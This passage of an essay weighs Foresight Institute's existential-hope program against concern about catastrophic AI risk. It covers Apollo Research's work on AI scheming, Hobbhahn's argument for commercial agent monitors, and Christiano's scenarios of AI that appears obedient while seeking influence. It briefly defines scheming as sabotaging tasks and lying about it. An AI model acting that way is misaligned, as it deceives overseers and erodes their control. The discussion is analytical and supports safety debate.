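Oettingen's remedy is "mental contrasting", in which people imagine the outcome they want and, immediately afterwards, the main obstacle to it. Researchers often add an if-then plan for dealing with the obstacle. In 2021, Guoxia Wang, Yi Wang and Xiaosong Gai pooled 21 studies of the combined method, with about 16,000 participants, and found that it improved goal attainment by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to medium effect. It worked better when an experimenter guided people through it (0.47 standard deviations) than when they worked from written materials (0.28).

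The 2025 course has most of these ingredients, since participants name an obstacle and an action for today. But the obstacle comes three modules after the vision, so anyone who drops out early gets only the fantasy, and nothing links the obstacle to the action. It is also unclear how far Oettingen's findings apply to the course, because her participants mostly had personal goals that depended on their own effort, whereas the world of 2035 depends on billions of other people. A participant who learns something about AI policy has also gained from the course, even if she never acts on her vision.

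Worldbuilding might work better in a session at Vision Weekend than through an online worksheet, if guidance from a person matters as much in worldbuilding as it did in the pooled studies. Nobody appears to have evaluated the Vision Weekend sessions.

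## How does the hopeful framing fit with discussion of catastrophic risk?

Vision Weekend regularly includes talks about the dangers of AI, but Foresight tends to keep them separate from sessions on existential hope. In London in June 2026, researchers discussed AI safety on Saturday, and the hope track closed the program on Sunday. In San Francisco five months later, "Secure & Sovereign AI" and "Existential Hope" were separate themes. Some speakers work on both AI safety and existential hope.

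### What speakers have argued about AI risk

Apollo Research, which sponsored the AI track in London, tests advanced AI systems for dangerous behavior. Foresight Institute's invitation, *Vision Weekend United Kingdom*, listed Apollo's head, Marius Hobbhahn, as a speaker on AI scheming. An AI system is scheming if it secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend, for example by sabotaging a task and then lying about it.

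Foresight Institute lists the recording as "The Case for AGI Safety Products". The subject is still related to scheming, because one use for such products could be to catch schemers. There is no published transcript, but Hobbhahn has written an essay with the same title, and the talk probably followed it fairly closely.

In *The case for AGI safety products*, Hobbhahn defines an AGI safety product as one that meaningfully increases AGI safety and makes a profit. His favorite candidate is software that monitors AI agents. Only a few AI companies need to know whether a powerful internal system is scheming, but almost any company that uses agents wants to know whether they are leaking its secrets. Hobbhahn argues that developers could adapt a well-calibrated monitor from one kind of failure to the other. In the meantime, they would improve it quickly because common problems produce a lot of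 feedback.

The argument depends on future AI resembling today's. In the longer *The case for AGI safety products* on LessWrong, Hobbhahn calls this "a very load-bearing assumption" and says that anyone who thinks safety mostly requires a theoretical breakthrough should not be convinced. The argument also depends on customers wanting roughly what reduces extreme risks. If they don't, he thinks safety products are "an actively bad idea", since a company would drift toward whatever sells. He expects monitoring to meet this second condition but admits that nobody has yet verified it in practice.

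Hobbhahn published the longer version alongside the news that Apollo was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Apollo, which sponsored the conference, was already building tools to monitor coding agents, so its head was using his talk to argue for the kind of product it makes. This doesn't make him wrong, and he is more open about the weak points than most people selling a product.

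The investor Brandon Goldman gave a related talk in Puerto Rico in February 2026, which Foresight Institute's *Vision Weekend Puerto Rico 2026* lists as "For-profit Investing for AI Alignment". Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend. Little about the talk is public beyond its title. Goldman, who is Foresight's volunteer treasurer, calls himself an "optimistic futurist" in his Foresight profile, *Brandon Goldman*, and says he works on AI safety to reduce existential risks. He gave feedback on an earlier essay, *There should be more alignment driven startups*, which warns that humanity may be on track to lose control of its future and recommends startups as an underrated way to prevent this. Goldman may not agree with all of the essay, but it suggests the kind of case he probably made.

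Hobbhahn and Goldman both treat catastrophic risk as a problem to address by building companies. That suits an audience of founders and funders, but it leaves out responses that nobody can sell, such as a treaty or a pause. Foresight has hosted a much bleaker view elsewhere. In a debate it released as *Eliezer Yudkowsky vs Mark Miller ASI risks similar premises*, Yudkowsky, a writer known for predicting that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, warned of catastrophe if people fail to control AGI. Miller, a computer scientist, wanted to decentralize power and preserve human institutions. The main-track speakers Foresight announced for November 2026 included Miller but not Yudkowsky.

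Anders Sandberg comes closest to putting risk and hope in the same talk. At the December 2025 edition he spoke on "AI & Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for the all-powerful state that people accept in exchange for peace. That talk has no published summary, but a similar one he gave for Foresight, *Law, Liberty and Leviathan*, does. In it, Sandberg starts from the idea that societies need laws, markets and even queues because coordination is hard and people can think about only so much at once. AI could do much of this coordinating for them, and do it better, but human decisions might then become unnecessary for producing wealth. Sandberg asks whether people can get the benefits of better coordination "without losing a liveable niche for humanity".

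In this scenario, people might be rich and safe but have no real say in what happens next. It doesn't require an AI to scheme or anyone to die. Under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's 2015 definition, it could still be an existential catastrophe, much like the totalitarian regime in their example, if most of the future's expected value were lost along with people's influence. The hope and the danger also have the same cause here, so it would be hard to give them separate tracks.

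The separation in London may not have mattered much to people who stayed for both days. The sponsor e184 reported that hearing AI researchers discuss safety made its team more optimistic about similar future conversations in brain-computer interfaces and reproductive technology.

### The case for describing good futures

According to its podcast description, Foresight Institute started the Existential Hope program to collect positive scenarios, so that more people would commit to a better future, and to map the challenges on the way there. This assumes that people have trouble aiming for something they have never pictured.

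Erkers took up the same problem in *Six Gutenberg Revolutions in a Row* (Liu, Palmer and Erkers, 2026), an interview for the magazine Asterisk with two science fiction writers, Ken Liu and Ada Palmer, who is also a historian. In her introduction, Erkers wonders why people's imaginations "keep sliding toward empire and catastrophe". Part of Palmer's answer is that empires are easy to write about because a few characters hold all the power, whereas a republic with dozens of interlocking offices makes for a difficult novel. Palmer recommends trying to write fiction about the European Union. If she is right, the futures people imagine depend heavily on what makes a good plot, and there is some value in deliberately working out the duller ones.

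Another of Palmer's examples is less helpful to the program. The fourteenth-century poet Petrarch could imagine political change but not the end of disease, and people have since made more progress against plague than against war. So people can reach a future without earlier generations having imagined it, and imagining it isn't always enough. A defender could plausibly reply that the scientists who eliminated particular diseases did imagine doing so, but those scientists only needed to picture the end of one disease, not a whole society. Their example supports setting goals for particular technologies, as Foresight asked its members to do in 2018, more than it supports worldbuilding.

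A different argument is that avoiding disaster isn't enough to make the future good. Stephen Cave, who directs the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, defends a version of it in *Principles for a New Utopianism* (Cave, 2026). He argues that if AGI is going to transform society, people must decide which transformations they want as well as avert apocalypse. He wants a "pragmatic utopianism" of humility and hope that learns from the turmoil of the twentieth century. Humility matters because several regimes then killed millions of people in pursuit of a perfect society. Nick Bostrom, who did much to get philosophers thinking about extinction, has also turned to utopia. He told The Independent that people will at some point have to deliberate about where to steer the world, "assuming we get the chance to do this at all".

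Effective altruists have debated how to divide their efforts between improving the future and helping humanity survive to see it. In his essay series *Better Futures*, William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, presents improving the future as a complement to preventing catastrophe. His basic model multiplies the chance that humanity survives by how good the future would be if it did. Suppose the chance of survival is 80%, but a typical surviving future is only 10% as good as the best achievable one. The expected value is then 8% of the best. Eliminating extinction risk would raise it to 10%, while doubling the quality of surviving futures would raise it to 16%.

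A natural objection is that extinction is permanent, whereas a better institution may not outlast its founders. MacAskill answers that some events in the near future could fix humanity's course for a very long time. Another essay in the series, *How to Make the Future Better*, suggests keeping options open by preventing autocracy after AGI, delaying decisions about who governs space, and making new global institutions explicitly temporary. Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, the research group behind the series, was listed as a speaker in London.

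None of these proposals requires a picture of daily life in a good future. They are closer to the 2015 paper's idea of hope, in which people prepare for whatever comes. MacAskill's argument is therefore a good reason to care about the quality of the future, but a weaker reason to write scenarios about it.

Hope might also attract people who would ignore or avoid a warning. In *Our culture needs to defeat dystopia*, McKee claims that constant dystopian talk leaves young people "paralysed by despair", and he credits the moon landings with drawing record numbers of students into science. But the landings were a real achievement, and a hopeful scenario might not have the same effect. Warnings can attract attention too. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that many of the people building advanced AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone within a decade. Nine days later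 The New York Times published an editorial, with a fairly cheerful headline, on how society could restrain the technology.

### Does hope make the danger look smaller?

*The sirens of the AI apocalypse*, Mudd's essay in Prospect magazine, starts from Coxon's resignation and the Times editorial and explains well why hopeful scenarios could mislead. Mudd draws on the philosopher Günther Anders, who argued after Hiroshima that people had become able to produce far more than they could imagine. She thinks AI is an extreme case. People can picture nuclear war as a mushroom cloud, but "loss of control over superintelligence" brings almost nothing to mind. Benefits such as cured diseases, abundance and cities on other planets are much more vivid. Mudd is writing about Silicon Valley in general, not Foresight, but her point applies to any program that works hard to make one side more vivid.

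The computer scientist David Duvenaud had a similar worry about a workshop on civilization after AGI that he helped organize in July 2025. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, he said he hoped the event would show that "there is still basically no plan or positive vision out there", but feared it would make the experts look calm instead. When experts discuss a problem, an audience can easily assume that someone has it under control.

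Participants in Foresight's 2025 course have to think about obstacles and crises, but they start from a scenario in which AI is already under human direction. The scenario therefore assumes an answer to the question that worries safety researchers most, which is whether humans can control AI.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, described two ways for people to lose control in *What failure looks like* (2019). In one, people train AI systems to pursue goals that are easy to measure, and these goals gradually displace what people actually want. In the other, training produces systems that seek influence and behave well only while that helps them get it. In both, AI can look useful and obedient for a while before people lose control. A world like the course's 2035 could be an early stage of either, though Christiano wasn't writing about existential hope.

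MacAskill's model helps clarify this disagreement by multiplying the chance of survival by how good the future would be if we survive. With an 80% chance of survival and futures that are 10% as good as they could be, ten extra percentage points of survival raise expected value from 8% to 9%, while ten extra points of quality raise it to 16%. If the chance of survival is instead 20% and surviving futures are 50% as good as they could be, ten extra points of survival raise expected value from 10% to 15%, while ten extra points of quality raise it to only 12%. Raising the lower number by a point adds more value, so someone who thinks an AI takeover is likely should put survival first unless quality is much easier to improve.

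Positive scenarios can still be useful, even to someone very pessimistic about AGI. People may be more willing to give up or delay AGI if they can see a good future without it, and the Tool AI pathway is an attempt to describe one. That hopeful scenario is also a safety proposal, which is probably the best reply Foresight has. The same reply doesn't work for a scenario like Paretotopia, which includes AGI but doesn't explain how people keep it under control.

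If Mudd is right that people find the danger hard to imagine, worldbuilding could help them imagine it in more detail. A group at Vision Weekend could build two versions of 2035, one in which people kept control of AI and one in which they lost it, and then look for the point where the two diverged.

### Whose hopes are they?

Critics of technologists' visions often complain that a small and wealthy group is deciding what everyone should want. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, accuses technology's "prophets" of presenting godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. He is criticizing the industry at large, and his complaint also covers a lot of talk about risk, so replacing the hope track with another safety track would not answer it.

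The optimists and pessimists often want similar things. *What AI debates have to do with alchemy* (Farrell, 2026) reviews Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever*, which opens with Yudkowsky's ideas. Yudkowsky may be the best-known pessimist about AI, but his ambitions for humanity include perfect health and immortality. He and many Vision Weekend speakers seem to disagree much more about how likely such a future is than about whether it is desirable. People who don't want to live forever, or who mainly want secure work and a decent place to live, might not feel that either side speaks for them.

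The Asterisk interview shows that Erkers is willing to hear this. Liu told her that people invoke history to justify power, since someone who claims to be "just an agent of history" doesn't have to defend a choice. Palmer objected to promoting science and engineering while treating the humanities and social sciences as lesser partners. Liu also thought that the threat to jobs began long before AI. He said that customer service was a respected profession forty years ago, but that employers then turned it into reading from scripts, which made workers easy to replace with language models. Erkers wrote that the two talked about work far more than she had expected.

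This is a real reply to the charge of narrowness, but it appeared in a magazine, and neither Palmer nor Liu is on Foresight's published speaker lists for London or San Francisco in 2026. The listed speakers are mostly scientists, founders and investors. Exceptions include the November speakers from the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Human Rights Foundation, who presumably care a lot about who controls AI.

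The hope track had no named sponsor in London, so sponsors are a smaller problem for it than one might expect. Companies can still influence the conversation in other ways. Cave's essay appeared on a site run by the DeepMind Institute, which researchers at Google and Google DeepMind started. Cave is a university academic, and the site has a disclaimer that its essays are not Google's official view. But a company building AGI benefits if people debate which utopia to build with it and spend less time on whether to build it at all.

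### Can hope become a cover for speed?

If a wonderful future is within reach, every year of delay does harm. Mudd finds this reasoning in the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, which she reads as treating hesitation as a cause of preventable suffering and death. The reasoning has some merit, since more people would die if a cure for a common cancer arrived a year late. But it supports haste only if going faster doesn't much increase the chance of losing everything.

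Some of Foresight Institute's own language invites the suspicion that its hopeful framing conflicts with concern about catastrophic risk. It promised a gathering in Puerto Rico of "the world's most ambitious researchers, builders, and accelerationists". It said the second day of the December 2025 edition was about how to bring good futures "to life, faster".

Foresight could answer that it wants to speed up particular things, such as longevity research or fusion, and that d/acc explicitly favors technologies that protect people. The physicist Michael Nielsen defends a similar optimism in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), where his central question is how to benefit from technology while also supplying enough safety. But the December and Puerto Rico editions both had the theme "AI for X", meaning the use of AI to advance other fields. When progress in medicine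 or energy depends on better AI, it is harder to want that progress sooner without also wanting better AI sooner. Narrow AI tools would ease this tension if they turn out to be good enough.

Even safety work can speed up AI development. In a comment on Hobbhahn's longer post, a reader who was considering building safety monitors worried that in practice they would just make AI reliable enough for companies to use more of it. Someone who appears to be Hobbhahn replied that good monitors might make commercial AI more capable, but were very unlikely to advance the most powerful systems, which hundreds of people at the AI companies already work on full-time. The reader answered that monitors would still make those systems more profitable to develop. That seems right, so the case for monitors depends on how much danger they catch.

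Hope can also be a reason to slow down, because people who see a very good future as possible have more to lose if things go wrong. Forethought lists slowing the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves AI, as one way to make the future better. None of the themes Foresight announced for its 2026 editions was about slowing down. A session on slowing down in the hope track would be a good answer to the criticism that hope is only an argument for moving faster.
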